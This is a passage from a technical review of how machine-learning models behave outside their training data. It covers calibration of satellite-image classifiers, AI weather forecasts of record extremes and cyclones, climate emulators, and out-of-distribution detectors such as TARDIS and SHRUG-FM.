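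The hypothesis is also incomplete. If the head received almost the same numbers, it should have given almost the same answers, but accuracy collapsed, so something in the embeddings that matters for the answer must have changed. The measure of rigidity could have missed this change because it is insensitive to directions in which the embeddings vary little. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to train encoders that differ only in their pretraining images.

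### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in water falls from 84% to 63%. The order of the scores doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled images held back from training. In one test by Guo and colleagues, this method cut a network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

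Temperature scaling assumes that later images come from the same distribution as the held-back images used to fit the temperature, T. Lehmann and colleagues fitted T on 400 clean images. At cloud severity 3, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the satellite-pretrained models was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. A value of T that suits 84% accuracy is far too low when accuracy is 34%, and the developer has no labelled cloudy images to fit a better one.

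Temperature scaling can make calibration worse. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several recent photo classifiers were underconfident on clean images. Scaling corrects this by raising their confidence, but confidence should fall when corruption lowers their accuracy. For the model EVA, scaling increased the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.034 at the highest corruption severity.

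Roschewitz and colleagues had more success when they added some unrelated photographs of textures to the set used for fitting T. This improved calibration on shifted data across their eight tasks, but often worsened it on familiar data.

### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several models. If one of two models gives corn 95% and the other gives soybeans 95%, the average is about 50% for each, so disagreement lowers confidence. Lehmann and colleagues trained an ensemble of five heads from different random starting points. At cloud severity 3, the ensemble lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the encoder Clay from 0.50 to about 0.45. For Prithvi, it helped slightly at severity 3 but made things worse at severity 5.

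The five heads all take the same frozen embedding as input. If cloud moves that embedding towards the wrong class, they will probably all make the same mistake, as the trees of a random forest tend to agree outside their training data. Roschewitz and colleagues instead combined three separately trained networks and found ensembles to be among the most effective ways to improve calibration under shift. Their tasks and shifts were different, so we can't tell from the two results how much of the benefit came from training whole networks separately.

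Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the usual head with a Gaussian process, which averages over many functions that fit the training examples instead of using just one. Its confidence falls where those functions disagree. This roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy. But it tripled the ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108, which makes it a poor choice for a service whose images are mostly clear. The Gaussian process was also harder to train, and the researchers abandoned their first version because its results were unstable.

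### Abstaining when confidence is low

A system can also pass the images it is least confident about to a person. Lehmann and colleagues withheld the least confident 10% of answers and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved. The improvement shrank towards zero as the corruption got worse, and for a few encoders accuracy fell slightly.

Part of that decline follows arithmetically from the lower accuracy. At 84% accuracy on 1,000 clean images, withholding 100 outputs that are all errors would raise accuracy to 840 / 900, or 93%. At 15% accuracy, doing the same would raise it only to 150 / 900, or 17%, because 750 errors would remain.

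A second score covers every possible share of withheld answers instead of a fixed 10%. It is 0 if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The score rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.201 at cloud severity 5. Withholding answers at random would score about 0.15 given the accuracy on clean images and about 0.28 given the accuracy on cloudy ones. Confidence therefore still helped to identify errors under heavy cloud, but much less than on clean images.

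Confidence may be more useful for choosing which images to inspect than which pixels to distrust. In *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025) tested common uncertainty measures on maps of crops in France and forest types worldwide. The measures had limited success at finding misclassified pixels but were much better at finding images that the model had mapped badly. Results varied with the dataset and architecture, so Rey and colleagues recommend reserving a test set for checking uncertainty. They did not test the measures on new regions or seasons.

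### What changes with full fine-tuning

*Beyond Accuracy* tested frozen encoders on synthetic corruptions, so it does not show how a fully fine-tuned model would behave on real images from a new place. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so it could make the embeddings less rigid.

Evidence from other models is mixed. Roschewitz and colleagues tested classifiers under real shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. However, none of the datasets consists of satellite images, and a classifier can be better calibrated than one trained from scratch without being well calibrated.

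Hekler and colleagues found that corrupting ordinary photographs lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of recent models, because their accuracy fell towards their initially low confidence. After full fine-tuning on images of skin lesions, the ECE instead rose along with the error rate. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. A crop-mapping model fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled fields may behave more like the skin-lesion models.

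Doerksen and Kerner found that the fine-tuning method made little difference to satellite models' performance, but that finding doesn't cover the models' confidence. No one has yet fully fine-tuned the encoders from *Beyond Accuracy* and measured their ECE both under the same simulated cloud and on the real shifts in EarthShift. Until someone does, a developer can't assume that full fine-tuning will fix the overconfidence, and would have to check on labelled images from the new conditions.

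## Weather models and conditions absent from their training record

Labelled images from new conditions are expensive, but weather forecasters can check every forecast against the actual weather within days. They can also compare AI models, which rely only on their training examples, with physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of air that still hold in a record-breaking heatwave. If AI models always failed outside their training data, they would fail in unprecedented weather while physics-based models kept working. Some studies have found roughly that, and others have found the opposite.

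### How an AI weather model works

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining old observations with a physics-based model. Each training example pairs the temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at every point of a global grid with their values usually six hours later. To make a forecast, the model predicts the values six hours ahead from the current ones, then uses that prediction as its next input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

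The laws of physics don't change, so unprecedented weather is close to a pure covariate shift. A model that learned the right relations from ordinary storms could in principle apply them to stronger ones.

### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by training the model FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. From one version they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so this took out roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above on the five-step scale. The removed moments made up a quarter of the data, so for a control version they removed a random quarter but kept the strong storms.

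The researchers trained each of the five versions five times from different random starting points, which made 25 models. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

| Left out of training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, no strong cyclones | About the same |
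| Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics | Storms barely get below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Some skill in the Western Pacific |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts from the first two versions showed the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the third version showed Lee weakening at first, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. When the researchers started a forecast with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the third version predicted that it would weaken.

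The usual tests would not have revealed that the third version missed the strength of major hurricanes. It was about as accurate as the first two on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The third version's training data included low pressures, because winter storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean were more useful. The version trained without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as the full one on three of the 13 Western Pacific test storms.

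The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it takes relatively little computation to train, though each of the 25 versions still took about a week on four high-end processors. They expect other AI weather models to share the limit because those models learn in the same way, but they didn't test any. The experiment also required more extrapolation than most models will face in use. The ERA5 record contains Category 5 storms, so a model trained on all of it would have to extrapolate only for storms stronger than those in the record.

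### Records for heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used weather that was unprecedented, at least locally. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records. In 2020, the weather over land broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave counts many times because it breaks records in neighbouring cells.

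Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models mostly did better across all the weather of 2020, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range, with the largest gap in forecasts a few days ahead. The AI forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. They describe this as a soft cap on the forecasts and conclude that the models have trouble extrapolating. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

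### Why the best average forecast misses records

A soft cap can also appear in a perfect forecast, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record*. Models such as GraphCast learn by minimising squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average of all possible weather outcomes.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 39. The best single forecast is 38. If the temperature reaches 40, it beats the record by 1 degree and the forecast is 2 degrees too low. If it reaches 42, it beats the record by 3 degrees and the forecast is 4 too low. Anyone who looks only at record-breaking days will see larger errors the more the temperature exceeds the record, even though no forecaster could have done better. At 34 or 36 the forecast is too high, and over all days the errors cancel.

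Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object to the comparison with HRES for a related reason. HRES calculates one physically possible course of the weather, which may well include a record, whereas an average seldom does. The two forecasts estimate different quantities, so the researchers think comparing them on record days gives little evidence about which method is better.

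This argument explains the soft cap better than it explains why HRES was more accurate than the AI forecasts. In the example, a single run like HRES would be one draw from the same five temperatures. On a day that reaches 42 °C, its root-mean-square error would be 4.9 degrees, against 4 for the average, so the average should be more accurate even on record days. Either the AI forecasts are poor averages in unprecedented weather, as Zhang and colleagues think, or HRES had another advantage, such as better information, a general tendency to run warm, or favourable reference data.

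Zhang and colleagues checked for the selection effect by repeating the test on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, whatever the weather turned out to be, and HRES still performed better. The choice of reference data is harder to rule out as an explanation. The main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, which estimates the state of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast. A second test used AI versions adapted to the operational analysis and scored every model against it. HRES again performed better, but the analysis comes from HRES's own system. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the reference could reverse the ranking.

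### Ensembles in record heat

Weather services run an ensemble of several dozen forecasts with small variations rather than rely on a single forecast. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a new record is 30%. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, which researchers can compare directly with ECMWF's. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't.

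Wessel and colleagues compared two Google models with ECMWF's ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the ensemble with a standard statistical correction, fitted to its errors in 2018 and 2019. The table shows how much each forecast improved on the raw ECMWF ensemble's Brier score three days ahead and, for forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, how often a record was hotter than every run in the ensemble.

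| Ensemble | Better Brier score for records | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every run of the raw ECMWF ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead. The second row suggests that many such misses had little to do with the physics of extreme heat. The ensemble's runs were too similar and tended to be too cool, and a simple correction for this removed most of the misses. The AI models still had clearly better Brier scores.

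The size of that lead depends on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The table uses the operational analysis, on which Google's models had trained. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score on records for some forecast times. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models' Brier scores for records were still 7 to 19% better than the ensemble's, but 50 to 52% of the station records were hotter than every AI run, and 62 to 63% were hotter than every ECMWF run.

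Wessel's records are relative to 1979–2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. Some of the "records" may therefore have been no hotter than days in its training data. Van Velthoven's comparison avoids this problem by using records up to 2021. On a coarser grid, four AI ensembles predicted record heat and cold better than ECMWF's ensemble at almost every forecast range, even when judged against ERA5. For heat, their advantage grew with the margin over the old record, partly because ECMWF's ensemble predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme.

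This is good evidence against the claim that AI forecasts are generally worse than physics-based ones in record heat. But both studies cover a single year, and Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation.

### Cyclone tracks and cyclone winds

AI ensembles have also done well on tropical cyclones, with one weakness. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. It scored each ensemble by the probability it gave to a storm's observed positions. FGN beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms. An operational version of GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 78%.

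Both AI models underestimated the peak winds, except at long range. FGN's tracking was better, but its winds were no more accurate than GenCast's. ECMWF's ensemble stayed closer to the reference winds.

These results fit those from FourCastNet, which could forecast the paths of Category 5 storms without having trained on a strong cyclone. A storm's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not unusual. The 2025 storms also included many of ordinary hurricane strength, so a good average score is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts storms beyond the record. The researchers excluded twelve more storms because too few runs contained a cyclone that they could match to the real one. The test included only storms that really happened, so it couldn't count false alarms.

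When an AI model forecasts winds that are too weak, the cause may be its training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 understates the strongest winds because its grid is too coarse to capture a cyclone's core, and a model trained on it will repeat the error even for kinds of storm that are well represented in the data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), by Alet, Andersson and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several weather agencies, supports this explanation. They trained a model on atmospheric data together with observed records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its average forecasts of wind strength were more accurate than those of a specialised US hurricane model with much higher resolution. Adding the observed records thus removed much of a weakness that might have looked like a limit of AI. Those records included strong cyclones, so the result doesn't show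 how the model would handle a storm stronger than all of them.

### Dubai's rain and storms from elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm brought about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm. (ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.)

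In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) explain how this could happen even though FourCastNet had failed on strong cyclones. Rain this heavy was new to Dubai, but storms of the same type had brought as much or more to other places in the Northern Hemisphere, and a model can transfer what it learned there. The researchers call this translocation, as distinct from extrapolation, which would mean forecasting a storm stronger than any of its type in the training data.

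To test the explanation, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped 12-hour rainfall at 30 mm for similar storms outside the Dubai area and left Dubai's own data unchanged. The new version still forecast the right winds and pressures for April 2024, and its global accuracy hardly changed, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm.

This is strong evidence that rainfall elsewhere affects the forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. The altered data contained heavy storms with the wrong amount of rain, so GraphCast learned that conditions like Dubai's bring 30 mm. FourCastNet's data, by contrast, simply lacked heavy storms. A cleaner test would remove the heavy storms from GraphCast's data and train the model from scratch, which the researchers considered too expensive.

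GraphCast also underestimates very heavy rain when its training data include similar storms. Those data included a storm with 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm for the five heaviest comparable storms in the test period, each of which brought more than 90 mm in 12 hours. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to blurring. If a model puts a small patch of heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once where the rain fell and once where it was forecast, so training favours a smoother map. Blurring gets worse at longer range. A third model, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, and rarity can't explain the difference because both forecasts were for the same storm.

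McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) report similar smoothing in *WP-MIP*, a comparison of single forecasts from weather centres around the world. Some centres now use an AI forecast to steer the large-scale weather in a physics-based model, which adds the local extremes.

The distinction between locally new and globally new weather also helps reconcile the results on heat with those on cyclones. Both Zhang and Wessel defined records separately for each place and month. A March record in Siberia may be an ordinary temperature for April, or for somewhere further south. Most of the records were probably of this kind, so an AI ensemble could forecast them well without being able to extrapolate beyond everything in its training data. The disagreement between Zhang and Wessel depends on the type of forecast and the reference data, not on this distinction, because both studied the same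 kind of record.

One result suggests that some models can simulate storms more extreme than those in their training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a model of rainfall in southeast Texas after removing the 96 most extreme storm sequences, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the first hours of each removed storm, the model generated 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its peak intensity. But the researchers had instructed the model to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict whether one will occur.

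### Climates with no past counterpart

The problem is harder for climate emulators, which are AI models that imitate slow physics-based climate simulations. Users want them to project a future that will be warmer everywhere, so data from other places won't always include examples of the new conditions.

In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three emulators only on data for 1850 to 2014, then tested them on 2015 to 2023 and on two simulated futures up to 2100, one with low emissions and one with very high emissions. Temperature errors stayed fairly stable. Rainfall errors rose by up to 8.44%, with the largest changes in ClimaX, a large pretrained model that was also the most accurate of the three.

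The 8% rise in error can't show how much worse an accurate emulator would perform, because the emulators in this experiment were already inaccurate. Their errors ranged from 0.8 to 1.1 even on familiar data, while the best emulators achieve 0.2 to 0.3. An increase from 1.00 to 1.08 is 8%, but the same absolute increase would raise an error of 0.25 by about a third. The reference data for 2100 also come from another simulation.

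In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a test that uses real data. They trained up to 200 small networks to estimate monthly rainfall from the state of the atmosphere, using only data from the cooler season, and tested them on the warmer season. They then trained networks of the same designs on data from 1979–1988 and tested them on data from 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs that performed better when the season changed also performed better in the later climate. A developer could use the seasonal test to choose between emulators today, though summer only partly resembles a warmer climate.

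*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested ocean emulators on simulated conditions from about 6,000 years ago, which were not in their training data. The emulators reproduced much of the change in the ocean, but their natural swings, such as El Niño, were too weak. The researchers chose conditions that were new but within the range of the training data, so the study did not test a much warmer ocean.

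Emulators are also fast enough to simulate thousands of years, so they could be used to estimate how often very rare heatwaves occur. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained an emulator on 100 years of output from a simple physics-based climate model and used it to simulate 50,000 summers. The simulated heatwave frequencies were wrong even for events that occur about once a decade.

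The same emulator worked much better when used to select which physics-based simulations to continue. The researchers ran 400 simulations with the physics-based model and, at intervals, used the emulator to forecast which were heading for a heatwave. They copied those runs, stopped others, and adjusted the final probabilities to account for the copying. This gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, with about a hundredth of the usual computation for many of the rarest events. A poor emulator forecast could still cause the method to miss some heatwaves, but every heatwave it finds comes from the physics-based model.

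## Flagging a single unfamiliar image or reading

Unlike weather forecasters, users of a crop map may never learn the right answers, so any warning has to come with the map. Developers build out-of-distribution detectors to provide that warning. A detector scores each image or sensor reading by how much it differs from the training data and flags those that score above a threshold. A person can then check the flagged inputs, as with the low-confidence answers above.

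### Measuring how well a detector works

Researchers test a detector on familiar images, which resemble the training data, and unfamiliar ones, which don't. This table shows made-up results for 100 images of each kind, on a four-step scale of unfamiliarity.

| Score | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 65 |

The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. An unfamiliar image with a score of 4 scores higher than 95 of the 100 familiar images and ties with the other 5, which makes 97.5 out of 100. Unfamiliar images with scores of 3, 2 and 1 get 90, 72.5 and 30. The average over all 100 unfamiliar images is about 90, so the AUROC is 0.90, compared with 0.5 for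 guessing.

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but an operator has to pick one. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the table, that means flagging every score of 2 or more. This also flags 40 of the 100 familiar images, so the FPR95 is 40%.

Papers differ on which images they treat as "positives". *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used set of tests, uses the unfamiliar ones, as above. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the familiar ones. It sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar images the detector also accepts. The detector in the table has an FPR95 of 35% by that definition.

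Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar images are. If 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, flagging every score of 2 or more catches 95 of them but also flags 3,960 familiar ones, so only about 2% of the flags are right. Flagging only scores of 4 raises that to 12% but misses 35 of the 100 unfamiliar images.

### Four common scores

The simplest detector flags an image when the model's confidence in its top class, called the *maximum softmax probability*, is low. In the earlier land-cover example, with scores of 4 for water, 2 for cropland and 1 for forest, this probability was 84%. The detector misses every unfamiliar image that the model classifies with high confidence, as often happens under cloud. It also flags familiar images that fit two classes, such as a field that is half under water.

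*Energy* uses the class scores before softmax:

energy = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

An image is treated as unfamiliar if its energy is high. The land-cover image has an energy of −4.2. If an unfamiliar image's three scores were each 3 lower, the confidence would stay at 84%, but the energy would rise to −1.2. Energy fails when an unfamiliar image produces large scores, which can happen far from the training data. Tripling the three scores would give an energy of −12, so the image would look more familiar than the original.

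The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the embedding instead. For an embedding e and a class whose training images have the average embedding μ, the squared distance is

(e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

where the matrix Σ records how much the training embeddings vary in each direction. The detector takes the distance to the nearest class. If the numbers in the embedding vary independently, the formula divides each difference by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose the first number has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. An image that is off by 10 in the first number has a squared distance of 1, and an image that is off by 5 in the second has a squared distance of 25.

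A Mahalanobis detector gives less weight to differences in directions where the embeddings of familiar images already vary a lot. This is reasonable, but it means that the detector can miss large changes in those directions. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example with a model that classifies skin lesions. Some test photographs had ink marks on the skin, which were absent from the training photographs. The Mahalanobis detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which doesn't. Most of the 40 detection methods tested showed a similar effect. The paper attributes it partly to colour differences lying along directions in which the training embeddings already varied a lot, and removing those directions improved several methods. A detector might miss changes in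 brightness for the same reason if the satellite model was trained on images from all seasons.

*Nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from an image's embedding to its k-th closest training embedding, where the developer chooses k. It doesn't require each class to form one compact cluster. However, a rare crop with only a few training examples has no close neighbours, so the detector may flag it even if the model maps it well. Neither this score nor the previous one can detect what makes an image unusual if the embedding leaves it out.

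For a single sensor reading, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose river depths at a gauge have a standard deviation of 50 centimetres. If the gauge slips 20 centimetres down its post, each reading shifts by only 0.4 standard deviations. Nearly all the readings still look normal, so the fault shows up only when someone compares many of them.

### TARDIS

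These four scores need only the model and its training data. TARDIS, the method of Ekim and colleagues, also uses a collection of new images, which don't have to be labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. It works in four steps.

1. Run a sample of training images and the new images through the model. Record the activations, which are the numbers that one of the model's internal layers produces for each image.
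2. Sort all the images into clusters with similar activations.
3. Label a cluster familiar if at least 10% of its images come from the training data, and otherwise unfamiliar.
4. Train a simple classifier to predict these labels from the activations. It then gives any later image a probability of being unfamiliar.

For example, a cluster of 20 images counts as unfamiliar if one of them is a training image (5%) and as familiar if three are (15%). The original model does not change, so its accuracy stays the same.

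Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS in 17 set-ups. In seven, the new images came from a different place, date or disaster. In the other ten, they trained a land-cover model on nine of ten classes and used the remaining class as the unfamiliar one. The table shows some of the results.

| Model trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods in Nepal | Floods in the US Midwest | 1.00 | 1% |
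| Hurricane Matthew | Floods in Nepal | 0.98 | 7% |
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.89 | 37% |
| Nine land-cover classes | Sea and lake | 1.00 | 0% |
| Nine land-cover classes | Forest | 0.97 | 8% |
| Nine land-cover classes | River | 0.81 | 57% |
| Nine land-cover classes | Highway | 0.56 | 88% |

Detection of highways was close to guessing, probably because a road fills only a thin strip of the image and the rest shows fields or buildings of kinds the model was trained on. The choice of layer also matters. When the researchers trained the classifier on the true labels, the FPR95 for highways ranged from 83% with an early layer to 8% with a late one. The model did compute something that distinguished highways, but an operator would have to know which layer to use. Ekim and colleagues chose the layer for each set-up using known labels, which an operator wouldn't have.

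The tests were also easier than real use because all the new images were unfamiliar, whereas a real collection would mix familiar and unfamiliar ones. The paper's summary is more favourable than its individual results. It gives TARDIS an average AUROC of 0.95 for unseen classes and 0.98 for the other shifts, ahead of five other methods, but the 17 separate results average about 0.88 and 0.95. At 0.88, TARDIS would be slightly behind maximum softmax probability, which the paper reports as 0.90 for unseen classes.

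Ekim and colleagues then applied TARDIS to a model that maps field boundaries, using 500 training images and 1,200 random Sentinel-2 images from around the world. TARDIS mostly flagged deserts, such as the Sahara and the Australian interior, and icy regions. Once the field model had produced activations for all of mainland Africa, classifying them would take under four hours on one graphics processor. The operator has to repeat the clustering from time to time, since the first collection can't include kinds of image that appear later.

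The detection method can also affect how easy an unseen class is to detect. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested detectors on brain signals from people imagining body movements. Imagined hand movements were easier to detect as unfamiliar than other classes with one method and harder with another. So developers can't pick the best detector in advance if they don't know what the next unfamiliar signal will be.

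### Unfamiliar images that the model gets right

The deserts that TARDIS flagged contain hardly any fields. If the field model labels them as background, it is right, even though its training data included few such landscapes.

In a similar case, Almansour and Tonguz found that the accuracy of their smallest classifier fell from 98% to 84% on a second collection of aerial photographs. They tested how well six detectors, including maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance, could distinguish the two collections from single photographs. The AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.77, and the FPR95 was 83% to 88%. The Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC, and maximum softmax probability had the best FPR95. Statistical tests on batches of photographs generally detected the change better, but they can't identify which photographs are affected.

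TARDIS's higher figures don't prove that it is a better method, because the data were different and its training included examples of the new images. These six detectors were trained only on the old ones.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar photographs, with an AUROC of 1, would remove more right answers than errors. Out of 1,000 photographs from each collection, the classifier gets about 18 of the familiar ones and 156 of the unfamiliar ones wrong. The detector would flag all 1,000 unfamiliar photographs, which would remove 156 of the 174 errors but also 844 right answers, more than five for every error removed. A perfect detector of errors would flag only the 174 misclassified photographs and lose no right answers.

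The gap arises because Almansour and Tonguz used only shared classes, so the classifier could still give the right answer for every photograph. With an unseen class, such as highways in the TARDIS tests, every answer is wrong and flagging them all is correct. The harm from flagging right answers also depends on how flagged images are handled. If a person checks each one, flagging only takes extra time, but if software discards them, a whole region may disappear from the map.

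Almansour and Tonguz didn't measure how well the six scores separated wrong answers from right ones. The scores' low AUROC may partly reflect useful behaviour. This test penalises a detector for passing an easy photograph from the new collection, even though the user would want to keep the answer.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) examined this difference with ordinary photographs. They collected 31,807 pictures of 637 new kinds of object, keeping the style close to that of the training photographs. They compared nine detectors on these pictures and on pictures of familiar objects in new styles. Newer detectors reacted more strongly to a new style than to a new kind of object, even when both sets of pictures were about equally far from the training data. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich didn't change the classifier's answer, but two of the detectors ranked the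 picture as much less familiar. On new kinds of object, the newer detectors hardly improved on maximum softmax probability. The paper also cites several studies in which no modern detector beat maximum softmax probability at finding wrong answers.

Researchers disagree about which images a detector should flag. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that a good model should cope with new styles, so a detector should flag only new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* follows the same rule, under which a detector should accept a blurry picture of a dog if dogs are a known class. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), other studies flag every image whose appearance has changed. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*, propose flagging any image the model in use can't handle, whether the cause is a new class or a new style.

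The last rule suits map users best because they care about errors. In REOBench, haze ruins SatMAE's answers but not GeoRSCLIP's, so a detector following this rule should flag hazy images only for SatMAE. However, choosing which images to flag requires labelled examples of the model's successes and failures, and the choice may change if the model is retrained.

### Predicting failure from several signals

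*SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with geospatial foundation models that map burn scars, floods and landslides. It combines three kinds of signal for each image.

SHRUG-FM's first check is geophysical. It compares a site's elevation, land cover and water-related features with those of the places in the pretraining data, and counts how many pretraining images came from nearby. A site at the 99th percentile for elevation is higher than almost every place in that data.

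The second is the position of the image's embedding. Storing every pretraining embedding would take a lot of space, and developers don't always publish them, so SHRUG-FM summarises them as 64 cluster centres. It divides the embedding's distance to the nearest centre by the average distance in that cluster. A value of 3 means the image is three times as far from the centre as the average pretraining image in that cluster. Another score compares the distance to the nearest centre with the distances to all the others.

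The third is the uncertainty of an ensemble of mapping models. SHRUG-FM uses entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain and largest when it gives all answers equal probability, to separate two kinds of doubt:

disagreement = entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of the forecasts

If two models both give a pixel a 50% chance of being flooded, the two terms are equal and the disagreement is 0. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction is nearly certain, so the disagreement is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49.

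A small decision tree learns from labelled images which combinations of these signals go with a bad map. A map counts as bad if its F1 score is below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides, which are harder to map. The table shows the share of bad maps among all test images, and among those left after discarding the half that looks least reliable.

| Task | All images | Half kept, using disagreement alone | Half kept, using SHRUG-FM |
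|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | 33% | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| Floods | 21% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Landslides | 53% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

Discarding half the images helped a great deal, but using disagreement alone gave most of the benefit. The full system showed a clear gain only on burn scars, where its result varied by almost 4 points between training runs. The landslide test had just 68 images, so the difference in the last row amounts to less than one image. SHRUG-FM does better when Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues average over every possible share of discarded images.

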